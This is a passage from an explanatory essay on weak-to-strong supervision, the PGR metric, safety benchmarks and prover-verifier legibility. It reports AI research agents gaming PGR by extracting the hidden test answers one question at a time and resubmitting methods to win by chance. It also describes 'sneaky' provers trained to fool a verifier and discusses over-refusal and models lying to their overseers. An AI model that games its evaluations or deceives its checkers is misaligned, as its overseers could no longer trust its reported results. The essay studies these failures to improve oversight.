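| Student's error with correct labels | 2 | 2 |
| Student's error with weak labels | 3 | 6 |

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, reach the same figures in an example with two imaginary worlds. Each world has two supervisors, whose squared errors average 5. A student's error is a minimum of 2 plus any error it inherits from its supervisor. The students' errors average 3 in the world where they cannot represent the larger supervisor error, and 6 in the world where they can.

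Weak supervision can do harm because of the floor, the student's own unavoidable error. The student filters out part of the supervisor's error but adds the floor, so it beats its supervisor only if it filters out more than it adds. In the first world, it filters out 4 and adds 2, so its error is 2 lower than the supervisor's. In the second, it filters out 1 and adds 2, so its error is 1 higher. The theorem of Charikar and colleagues rules out a student worse than its supervisor by assuming that the student could learn the correct function, which makes the floor zero.

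A less accurate supervisor can produce a more accurate student. One of the paper's proofs uses two supervisors whose errors are unrelated. Suppose the first has a total error of 10.1, of which the student inherits 0.1, and the second has a total error of 1.1, of which the student inherits 1. The first supervisor's error is about nine times as large, but its student has less error. If a developer mixes the two sets of labels to make the mixture as accurate as possible, the second supervisor gets about 90% of the weight and the student inherits an error of 0.81. The best mixture for the student gives the first supervisor about 91% of the weight and reduces the inherited error to 0.09.

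These results cover students that respond linearly to their labels, such as a linear layer trained with fixed settings on a frozen network, but not fine-tuning a whole language model. Within that limit, a student can also correct its supervisor because training moves its outputs only part of the way toward the labels. Li and Cai describe a learner that halves every label. If the right answer is 1 and the supervisor's label is 2, the student correctly outputs 1. With a perfect supervisor, it would output 0.5. Early stopping and other limits on how far training moves a model can likewise correct exaggerated labels and introduce errors when the labels are right.

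The critics are therefore wrong to claim, as a general rule, that weak supervision only removes capability, but a strong student doesn't always avoid its supervisor's mistakes either. Whether it learns them depends on how they fit the student's representation. The same paper proves that a developer can't, in general, determine from unlabelled examples which case applies.

### What the OpenAI students recovered

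Burns and colleagues trained their students in 2023, before most of this theory existed. On three kinds of task, plain training on weak labels gave these results:

| Task | PGR | With a larger student and the same supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Above 20% even with the widest gaps in size; often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; sometimes above 40% when the models were close in size | Falls |
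| Predicting ChatGPT preferences | Usually about 10%; almost never above 20% | Roughly constant |

The language results fit the filtering account well. Larger students, which have better representations of the task, copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. In chess, larger students had more to gain from good labels but recovered a smaller share of that potential gain. Some large students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same models did without fine-tuning, which is the baseline that matters most to critics.

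In a separate chess test, the team trained models only on easy puzzles with correct answers. The models did better on average than without fine-tuning, but about the same or slightly worse on hard puzzles, so wrong labels were not the only difficulty in chess. Training only on easy problems would be convenient if it worked, because people can check them more reliably than hard ones. On the language datasets, large models trained only on easy examples often did well across the full test set, though harder training examples generally raised their accuracy.

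The poor result on preferences is the most worrying because developers use reward models to train assistants. Burns and colleagues list the difference between this task and the language datasets as an open question. Their students may have represented "the response people prefer" less clearly than, for example, whether a review is positive. One of their experiments supports this idea. Before training the student on weak labels, they fine-tuned it to predict the text of the conversations in the preference data, without telling it which responses people had preferred. PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model received the same fine-tuning. It reached 30% to 40% when they also stopped training at the best moment, which requires correct labels to identify. However, people or stronger models wrote some of the responses, so the students may have learned useful information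 from the text itself.

### Rewarding the student's own answers

If a student's internal knowledge is better than its labels, training could give that knowledge more weight. The confidence loss does so by adding a second term to the usual one:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor) + α × CE(student, student's own firm answer)

CE is cross-entropy, so the first term pulls the student towards the weak label. The second term pulls the student towards its own current answer, rounded to a definite yes or no, which makes it more confident in that answer. The weight α sets the balance between the two.

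The method rounds the student's probabilities to "yes" or "no" using a threshold set so that half the examples in each batch count as "yes", because the datasets contain equal numbers of each answer. This stops the student from becoming confident that every answer is "yes". The weight on the student's own rounded answers, α, starts at zero, so the student first learns only from the supervisor. α then rises steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so that the student's own answers count for more as it learns the task.

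Using the two terms is equivalent to training on a blended label, where α is the weight on the student's own rounded answer. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, the student gives it 0.9, and α is 0.75. The blended label is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.8. Plain training would pull the student from 0.9 towards 0.2, but the blended label pulls it only towards 0.8, so it still answers yes. Once α passes 0.5, which takes about 13% of training for the largest students, the blended label always falls on the same side of 0.5 as the student's rounded answer, whatever the weak label is. The supervisor can still influence the student through other examples, but its label on a single question can't reverse the student's answer to that question. This is close to what defenders of weak supervision describe, with the supervisor indicating the task and the student supplying the answers.

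Median PGR reached nearly 80% at the widest gap, and on many language datasets the student came close to its ceiling. The method slightly hurt smaller students, unsurprisingly, because the predictions of a student about as capable as its supervisor are not much more reliable than the supervisor's labels. The datasets on which the method failed include some where larger models did worse even with correct labels. On those, the extra term reinforced the student's misplaced confidence.

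The method is also hard to apply outside simple classification. Setting the threshold requires knowing roughly how often each answer should occur. This is practical when there are only a few possible answers, but not when the model writes an essay or a program. In early trials, related methods that reward confidence worked poorly when one answer was much more common than the other.

Several other ways of discouraging imitation, including stronger limits on how much the parameters could change, gave no significant improvement. Rephrasing the questions and rewarding the student for consistent answers didn't help significantly either. Keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when about 60% of its labels were correct, but not when about 70% to 80% were. The team didn't tune these methods fully, so the failures are weak evidence against them.

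### Taking smaller steps

In chess, students recovered much more of the gap when they were only slightly larger than their supervisors. The team therefore tried *bootstrapping*, in which a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then labels new puzzles to train an even larger one. They used two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student, with a new set of 50,000 puzzles for each step.

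Bootstrapping improved PGR, especially for the largest students. Accuracy kept rising as the student grew, whereas with plain training it had levelled off. In early trials, bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language datasets and not at all on the preference task. PGR on those tasks hadn't fallen as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so there was less to gain from dividing the gap into steps.

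Some researchers hope to align very capable models by bootstrapping, with each generation supervising the next. The chess result shows that intermediate models can help. But an intermediate model can pass on only what its own training preserved. The chain of chat models in the persona experiments learned to talk like pirates but lost much of its accuracy. Whether a chain gains or loses accuracy depends on whether each student filters out more error than it adds, and each student trains on labels that already contain the previous model's errors.

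### Why the scores may be too high

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results might overstate what weak supervision could do for models more capable than people.

One complication is *pretraining leakage*, meaning that the students' pretraining text contained human-level work on these tasks. Simple science questions like those in one of the datasets almost certainly appeared there in some form, and the chess games came only from fairly strong players. A model could not have learned abilities beyond any human's by reading examples of people using them, so those abilities might be harder to draw out.

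To test this, the team used DINO image models, which had been trained on unlabelled pictures and so had never seen a classification task. The supervisor, a much weaker image classifier called AlexNet, labelled pictures, and a linear layer on top of DINO's frozen representation learned from those labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, the larger student 64.2%, and a student trained on correct labels 74.9%. The larger student therefore recovered about 42% of the gap between AlexNet and the student trained on correct labels, a measure called PGR. The smaller student recovered about 58% of a narrower gap. These results show that weak supervision can draw out an ability that the student never saw demonstrated, but the test is small, and people still classify pictures well.

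The other reason is that pretraining did not teach the students to predict small models' mistakes, but it would teach a future model a great deal about human mistakes. In terms of Li and Cai's example, human errors might fall mostly in the part the student inherits.

When the OpenAI team trained students on different kinds of artificial errors, the students did better if the errors were harder to imitate. The confidence loss could still help when the errors were easy to imitate. This evidence is limited because the errors were artificial and the students were models from 2023. The team proposed, but did not run, a closer test in which young schoolchildren would supervise the strongest available models. The children's labels would contain the kind of human mistakes that those models have read about many times.

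## Telling better alignment from a change in capability

Two students with different goals could both reach a PGR of 0.9. One could be trying to answer correctly, while the other is trying to please whoever grades it and has learned that correct answers do so on this test. They give the same answers, so accuracy scores can't distinguish them.

PGR is calculated from three accuracy scores, so it rises whenever training draws out more of the student's ability, whatever the student's aims and even if the ability is harmful. For example, a fraudster could train a large model on a small model's guesses about which scam emails work best, and that student could also reach a PGR of 0.9.

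Choosing a task that concerns human wishes, such as predicting which ChatGPT responses people prefer, doesn't distinguish better alignment from a change in capability. A high score shows that the model can predict what people like, which a model that flatters people could also do.

### Two models with the same safety score

PGR can make a gain in capability look like better alignment. Critics of weak supervision worry that a loss of capability can also make a model look safer. Suppose a company has a coding model that writes password-stealing programs on request. The company tries two ways of training the model on a weak supervisor's ratings, and each produces a model that completes only 5 of 100 such requests. The figures in this table are invented.

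| | Harmful requests completed | Matched harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80 | 90 | 91 |
| Original model with a careful prompt | 25 | 89 | – |
| Weak supervisor | 5 | 20 | 23 |
| Model A | 5 | 87 | 89 |
| Model B | 5 | 21 | 25 |

The harmless tasks need the same skills as the harmful ones. One such task might be to write a password manager that reads and encrypts saved logins. Model A still completes nearly all of the harmless tasks, so it has kept the skill and declines to use it for theft. Model B fails at most of them. Its scores are almost the same as the supervisor's, which suggests that training has reduced its capability to the supervisor's level.

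The prompt result shows how much of the improvement required training. A written instruction alone cuts harmful completions from 80 to 25, and the model completes one fewer harmless task. Model A's training cuts harmful completions by another 20, to 5, with a loss of two more harmless tasks. If the prompt alone had cut harmful completions to 5, the training would not have reduced them any further.

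Model A's alignment tax is three harmless tasks out of 100. Model B lost 69, but calling that loss a "tax" is misleading because nothing in the table suggests that the model's aims improved in exchange.

For the last column, the company briefly retrains each model on correct solutions to a few other harmless tasks. Model B barely improves, so its skill is probably gone or hard to recover. If its score had jumped to 85, the skill would only have been hidden, and the company would need to repeat the harmful requests to check whether the ability to carry them out had also returned. Retraining can also teach a model something new, and the supervisor's gain of three tasks gives a rough idea of how much these examples teach a model that lacks the skill, though a larger model might learn faster.

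Model B does have one advantage, which is that nobody can trick it into writing a program that it can't write, whereas a clever prompt might get past Model A's refusals. But the company can expect this protection only where Model B lacks the skill. If Model B can still write persuasive emails, its low score on password theft is no reason to expect it to refuse to write fraudulent ones.

A model that refused every request mentioning passwords would also do badly on the harmless tasks. Researchers call this *over-refusal*, and you can usually tell a refusal from a broken program by reading the outputs. A general exam is a poor substitute for matched tasks, because Model B might still do well at history and school mathematics.

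### What safety benchmarks measure

Some published safety scores are ambiguous in the same way. AgentHarm is a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks for models that can use tools. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculate a model's safety on it as one minus the average share of each task that the model completed, so a refusal and a failed attempt both count as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score of 18 models, 0.89, and the second-lowest score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. It may have refused the harmful tasks or failed at them, and the safety score doesn't distinguish between the two. Low ability doesn't guarantee a high safety score, though, since Mistral-Nemo did worst on GPQA and scored only 0.35 for safety.

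Most safety tests count refusals, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), although newer work also considers whether a safe answer is helpful, for example because it explains why the model can't do what the user asked. If a test counts only refusals, a model can do well by refusing everything.

A test of judgement can reward indiscriminate caution too. R-Judge asks a model to label records of AI agents at work as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so

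F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so labeling every record unsafe gives an F1 score of 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that this strategy beat five of 21 real models, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe and on unsafe records, gives the same strategy 0.5, no better than guessing.

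In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked more generally whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, which was a weighted sum of its scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They chose the weights that best captured the differences between the models, and the resulting score accounted for about 70% of the variation. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on this score and their ranking on various safety benchmarks, where a higher score always means safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

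| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
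| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, the top five benchmarks are largely capability tests. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a capability gain as progress on safety. They argue that many methods in scalable oversight, where researchers often use GPQA and QuALITY, are general capability improvements presented this way. Weak-to-strong experiments that report only accuracy on question-answering datasets are open to the same objection.

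The table also supports the distinction between knowing what people approve of and acting on it. More capable models were better at recognising moral norms but more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction too, but warn against relying on it for a new benchmark without measuring the correlation.

The two negative correlations are more relevant to the criticism of weak supervision. Less capable models scored as safer on those benchmarks, so a training method that damaged a model might raise its safety score without improving its aims. A correlation across different models doesn't prove that weakening any one of them would raise its score, but researchers who use such a benchmark need to rule that out.

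These figures come from models available in 2024, and later work suggests that they depend heavily on which benchmark and models are used. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how prone models are to unsafe behaviour when they act as agents, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information, with a correlation of −0.44. Their results also show that a small sample can mislead, since the correlation between a model's general knowledge score and the share of safe records it correctly called safe fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20. They ran each model once per benchmark and call all their analyses exploratory.

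A benchmark that tracks capability across models can still be useful for comparing versions of one model. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated probabilities match what turns out to be true. Across chat models, its correlation with accuracy is 95.5%, but it may still isolate calibration when researchers compare several techniques on the same model. Weak-to-strong studies can also compare copies of one model. If two copies have equal general ability after different training, a difference in their safety scores is harder to attribute to capability.

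### Whether drawing out knowledge counts as alignment

Burns and colleagues would object to treating elicitation and alignment as separate here. In their view, a model that can write a very complicated program should also have a good idea of whether the program is safe and does what the user asked. Aligning the model on such a task then means eliciting that knowledge, and PGR is a reasonable measure of how much is elicited.

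This is a strong argument when the question concerns safety. An engineer who uses a model to find a hidden flaw in a program is better off, whatever the model's other goals are. But PGR is an average over questions whose answers the experimenters know. A model that answered a thousand such questions honestly and lied only about its own code would get the same score as one that never lied.

Jan Leike, a co-author of the OpenAI paper, wants models to answer difficult questions truthfully even when nobody can check the answers. The hope is that a model trained on questions people can answer, though less accurately than the model could, will learn the general idea of telling the truth and apply it to questions people can't answer. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, he calls this a "leap of faith", and he is not a fan of taking it. He expects a superhuman model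 to recognise when its developers are relying on answers they can't check, and thinks this would be "a particularly natural point for models to turn on us".

He suggests safer uses for the method. Developers could train their main model with some form of scalable oversight, then evaluate it with a separate reward model trained on people's imperfect labels. They could also compare the main model's claims with those of copies trained on human labels, with its own answers to the same question in another form, and with what researchers can learn from its internals. A model that passed every check would be either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar". Each added check makes consistent lying harder, so the plan works if the model isn't capable enough to lie successfully. A high PGR is then one piece of evidence among several, and it can be measured only on questions that someone could already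 grade.

The writer who proposed capping a weak supervisor's total influence argues more modestly that a way to learn from poor labels is clearly relevant to alignment, because we lack plentiful, reliable labels for human values. It would not necessarily solve alignment. Only a method whose students always generalised correctly, in every area, would do that, and it would also produce superintelligence.

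Researchers disagree about whether weak-to-strong generalization is a technique. On one view, the three-model experiment is a model of a problem, which is how to get good behaviour from an AI system that people can't grade well. Calling it an alignment strategy, on this view, confuses the problem with a solution. On another view, the term names a research area and the phenomenon of a student learning what its teacher was trying to demonstrate. It would become a technique once someone specified how people should give the demonstrations and how the student should use them. Leike, by contrast, treats weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight as two approaches, either of which could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly.

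The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects how to classify research. If the experiment is a test bed, it makes sense to classify each training method tested in it as alignment or capability research, but not weak-to-strong generalization as a whole. A method would count as alignment research if it made a student more honest without making it more able, and as capability research if it only raised the student's chess score.

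The forum post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* makes an objection that would apply even to a method that worked. It argues that developers should build AI systems only for simpler tasks that people feel able to judge, and should not aim for an AI that could run a company. On this view, research on supervising harder tasks mostly extends what AI can do. The post is about scalable oversight, but the argument applies equally to training a student to surpass its supervisor.

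Respondents disagree about what creates the danger. One argues that the risk comes from building models clever enough to run a company, whether or not anyone gives them the job, so making a model of a given size more useful adds comparatively little risk. Another expects AI companies to work on superhuman training for profit once it becomes feasible, and sees no reason for alignment researchers to help them. A third points out that getting a model to do simple things safely also advances capabilities, and accepts some of this as a downside of the work. They mostly disagree about what companies would do otherwise, which benchmark scores can't settle.

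The post's author later added that the main worry was circularity. Developers might argue that a system is safe because a safe assistant helped supervise it, even though nobody has shown how to build the first safe assistant. A chain of models in which each supervises the next has the same problem. Human labels give the chain a foundation, but an unreliable one when people can't judge the task.

### What happens when researchers optimise PGR

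The April 2026 Anthropic study by Wen and colleagues is a useful test of PGR as a target, because PGR was the only thing its automated researchers had to maximise. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 raised PGR on chat preferences from the human researchers' 0.23 to 0.97. This took about 800 hours of combined work and cost roughly $18,000.

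The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. The best of many attempts on such data usually looks better than it is, so 0.97 probably overestimates how well the method would do on new questions.

Some of the successful methods made limited use of the teacher. One, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's internal states, without using labels, for a pattern that separated better responses from worse ones. It used the weak labels to identify which side of the pattern was "better" and which training examples to favour, and to train the student briefly. The final stage used unlabelled examples to adjust the student to give confident verdicts that stayed the same when the two responses swapped places.

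Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how likely each weak label was to be correct. It based this estimate on the teacher's confidence, the student's preference and how much that preference changed when the question was reworded. Where a label looked unreliable, the method used the student's preference instead.

Both are sensible ways to draw out what a student has learned. But the teacher in these experiments represents human judgement, and PGR doesn't measure how much of that judgement the student retains. A student can score highly by relying mainly on its own predictions, which is dangerous only if those predictions are untrustworthy.

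The researchers tested whether two of the methods worked on the other tasks, allowing changes only to the training settings. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in judging mathematical answers and 0.47 in judging code. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse on code. This method relied on the answers that the student gave before any training, which were much less accurate for code. The difference between the mathematics and code results reflects what the student could already do, rather than better aims in mathematics.

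The trial on Claude Sonnet 4, which brought no significant improvement, used the method that estimates whether labels are correct. Wen and colleagues traced the failure to the strong model's own preferences, which were too weak on Anthropic's data to correct the teacher's labels. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew because they had it choose between A and B in a single step, without reasoning first. A low score can therefore mean that the researchers questioned the model poorly. Neither a low score nor a high one is evidence of how well a student is aligned.

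The agents also found ways to raise PGR that had nothing to do with weak supervision. Some trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. On the coding task, some ran the programs to see whether they worked. One grouped the programs by the language model that wrote them, then worked out which groups tended to be correct.

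The agents could extract the hidden answers by changing their prediction for one test question, leaving the others alone and checking whether their PGR went up. If the test has 1,000 questions and the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, one more correct answer raises accuracy by 0.1 points and PGR by 0.005, which is enough to show that the new prediction is correct. The agents did this for the five questions they were least certain about.

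The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and new ones appeared after they patched the system. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours. Testing on unfamiliar questions did not reliably help either, because in mathematics and coding the shortcuts also worked on test data that was meant to be different. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend trying any promising method on entirely new datasets.

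That is good advice for establishing that a PGR is real, but a real PGR still measures accuracy. The study also reproduces the problem that weak supervision is meant to solve. The researchers supervised capable agents using a score as a proxy for what they wanted, and the agents found unwanted and unforeseen ways to raise it.

### Measuring preferences instead of accuracy

Another approach is to train an assistant on weak feedback and test whether people would prefer its answers. Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, did this with models that were already small or old in 2024, when they ran the experiments. They trained their supervisor, the 125-million-parameter OPT-125M, on half of a public dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful and harmless of two responses. The supervisor then judged the pairs in the other half, and they trained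 larger students on its judgments. For comparison, they trained the same students on the human choices for those pairs.

Both groups learned by *direct preference optimization*, which makes a model more likely to give the preferred response and less likely to give the rejected one, without a separate reward model. The supervisor's rating of a response came from how much its own preference training had changed the probability of that response:

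rating = β × log(probability after training ÷ probability before training)

where β is a constant. The supervisor chose whichever response had the higher rating.

A large, separate reward model then scored the students' answers. The smallest student averaged 4.84 with weak feedback and 4.63 with human feedback, and the largest averaged 6.91 and 6.69, respectively. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts, the weakly supervised students won about half the time. A larger supervisor made little difference. GPT-4, which labelled the pairs from written instructions without training on the dataset, was a slightly worse supervisor than OPT-125M.

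This looks very different from the PGR of about 10% that Burns and colleagues usually found for preferences. They measured how accurately a student predicted people's choices, which Tao and Li call questionable because people choose inconsistently. The tiny supervisor matched people's choices on only 60.6% of pairs. On the others, the separate reward model scored the supervisor's choice higher 44.3% of the time. If human labels contain that much noise, a model trained on them is a poor ceiling for the PGR. Using the reward scores in the PGR formula could give a value above 1.

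One of Tao and Li's own checks makes the result harder to interpret. They trained a student only on pairs where the supervisor had chosen the response that people rejected. Its score still rose 1.79 points above the untrained model's, about two-thirds of the 2.61-point gain for a student trained on all the weak labels. They take this as a sign that many of the supervisor's disagreements with people were reasonable. But the untrained model was a base model, and the students were also trained to write the chosen responses before they were trained on the comparisons. Part of the gain probably came from learning to answer like an assistant.

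The reward score is a single number, and GPT-4 judged helpfulness and harmlessness together, so neither measure can show whether a student became safer or merely better at answering. The supervisor was also trained on human judgements, so the study is good evidence that a small model can cheaply extend a limited set of human labels, but much weaker evidence about supervising tasks that people can't judge.

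*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) reports preference scores and general ability separately. The method, first described in October 2025, has a weak model write answers for the strong one to learn from. It keeps two versions of the weak model, from before and after preference training, and chooses words whose probability the training increased. Each candidate word gets the score

log(probability after) − (1 − α) × log(probability before)

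with α between 0 and 1. When α is 1, this is ordinary text generation. Suppose α is 0.5 and two words are possible. The trained version gives the first a probability of 0.30 and the second 0.20, so it would ordinarily favour the first. But preference training left the first word's probability unchanged and raised the second's from 0.05. The scores are −0.60 and −0.11, so the method favours the second word. It ignores words that the trained version considers very unlikely, since a large increase from almost nothing could otherwise select nonsense.

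The strong model trains on the resulting answers, then learns by direct preference optimization to prefer them to its own. In the table, the strong model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the supervisor is a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. The preference column averages four win rates from two instruction-following benchmarks. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

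| Student | Preference | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before weak training | 35.2 | 71.8 | 80.4 |
| Plain training on the weak model's answers | 23.4 or 35.9 | 67.6 | 75.3 |
| Contrastive method | 52.7 | 71.4 | 80.2 |

Plain training gave a preference score of 23.4 when the answers came from the weak model before its preference training, and 35.9 when they came from the version after it. The paper gives only one set of ability scores for plain training and doesn't specify which version they belong to. Whichever it was, the student lost four to five points on both ability tests. If preference counts as alignment, that loss is a measured alignment tax, and the preference score improved by less than one point at best. As in the persona experiments of Somerstep and colleagues, the student was a finished chat model, so it had a lot of capability that training could reduce.

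With the contrastive method, the preference score rose by 17.5 points, while scores on seven ability tests each changed by less than one point. The comparison is between the same model before and after training, so the gain can't come from starting with a more capable model. Damage to the model's general knowledge or mathematics doesn't explain it either.

After the researchers trained the small Qwen supervisor with direct preference optimization, it averaged 37.8 on the preference benchmarks, higher than the student's 35.2 before weak training. The supervisor was weaker in general ability but slightly better at producing answers that the benchmarks reward, so the student may have learned a style in which its supervisor was ahead. Also, a win rate for following instructions does not measure honesty or how a model handles harmful requests.

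### Scoring safety and ability separately

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) comes closer to providing the measurements the invented table requires, although it was not designed to test weak supervision. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The rules forbade copying behaviour from a stronger model, and about three-quarters of the methods built training data partly from the small model's outputs.

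The score resembles PGR but uses a different baseline:

fraction closed = (score after training − score before training) ÷ (1 − score before training)

A model that behaves well in 40% of tests before training and 70% afterwards has closed half the gap to perfect behaviour. This measure compares the trained model with the same model before training and with perfect behaviour, so it doesn't depend on a supervisor's ability. For each kind of behaviour, the researchers used three to five benchmarks and took the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't succeed by solving two benchmarks and neglecting the third.

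A method also had to pass a check on general ability. The researchers rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at MMLU, GSM8K or a test of following instructions, however safe the model had become. They counted a score as clearly worse only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay below the old score, so a small loss could pass unnoticed. Some ideas from experienced human researchers improved safety but failed this check, and so scored zero.

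Telling better alignment from a change in capability matters most for benchmarks like MACHIAVELLI, which Chen and colleagues used to test methods for reducing power-seeking. In a 2024 comparison by Ren and colleagues, more capable models did worse on that benchmark, so a method that only made a model less capable might have appeared to reduce power-seeking.

The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for exploiting flaws in a reward). For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Methods chosen on that benchmark kept their benefit on larger models and nearly always did better in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers had not used those conversations to choose the methods, so the conversations are a fairer test than the April study's test set, which was consulted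 repeatedly. The agents still tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

In another experiment, a slightly weaker model did train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best of more than 50 attempts, which used around 2,400 examples, had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The researchers rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests or become more aware that it was being tested.

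Even so, this is little evidence about whether a weak supervisor's mistakes matter. The two models had similar scores, 156 and 158, on the capability index that the researchers used. The simulated conversations, rather than Sonnet's judgement, determined which attempts had worked. A developer whose only judge was a weak supervisor would not have scores from such conversations.

The ability check would detect a model that had become worse at mathematics or general knowledge, but it could miss one like Model B, which got worse only at a particular kind of programming. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm abilities they didn't measure. They also didn't test whether the safer behaviour lasts through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so later training might bring the old behaviour back.

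## Restricting a model to behaviour its overseer can check

A developer with correct answers to train on may still restrict a model to work that people can check, as the company does in the earlier example of structural engineering plans. One way is to train a model to write solutions that a much smaller model can judge. Another is to reward an agent for steps that its overseer approves of, regardless of their later results.

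### Solutions that a small model can check

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that learned to solve grade-school mathematics problems from human-written solutions, then underwent reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging solutions from less heavily trained models.

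The team wanted solutions to stay *legible*, meaning clear and easy to check. They trained the model, which they call the *prover*, alongside a *verifier* with about a thousandth of its pretraining compute. Ideally, the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them, and the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover that is trying to fool it. Each round of training has two phases:

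1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover learns two roles, which its prompt selects. In the "helpful" role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, then go into the verifier's training data for the next round. Both models start each round from their original parameters, so only the data changes.

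The reward for a solution depends on how it compares with the others the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions, and the verifier's scores for them average 2.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Difference from average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 4 | +2 | −2 |
| Correct | 3 | +1 | +1 |
| Correct | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −2 | −1 |

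Any solution that scores below average gets −1. The third solution is correct, but it gets −1, like the wrong answer below it, because the verifier gives it a low score. This pushes the prover towards solutions that the verifier can check, and probably reduces its accuracy somewhat. In the sneaky role, the first solution would get +2 and the second −1.

The team also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics.

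With the reward in the table, the sneaky prover needed more training in each successive round to fool the verifier, and the helpful prover became more accurate. In a test of legibility, 75 people made almost 16,000 judgements, with up to 45 seconds per solution. They could check the helpful prover's solutions from the end of training about as well as the original model's.

The prover gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained purely for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report final accuracies of 60% for the prover and 80% for the other model, so the original model would have scored about 40%. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a *legibility tax*, a form of alignment tax.

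### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overstated this loss of performance, because the prover had to use the same text to work out its answer and to justify it. A model might do better if it reached the answer in whatever way worked best and a second model then wrote a clear justification.

Kim and Lee tried this with small, older models. They trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form a verifier could check. The translator had to keep the final answer. It was rewarded for being convincing when that answer was right and penalized for being convincing when the answer was wrong.

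| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator removed almost all of the loss of accuracy. But the single model wrote its proof without reasoning first, and Kim and Lee say this could be another main reason for its low score. They saw that the translations generally became shorter and better structured, but did not test whether people found them easier to check.

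If the translations help people, a developer may not need to restrict how a model solves a problem, as long as someone can check the final answer. But a translated proof doesn't show how the solver reached its answer. This matters little for a mathematics problem, but more for an agent whose actions have consequences before anyone reads the explanation.

### Approving steps without waiting for results

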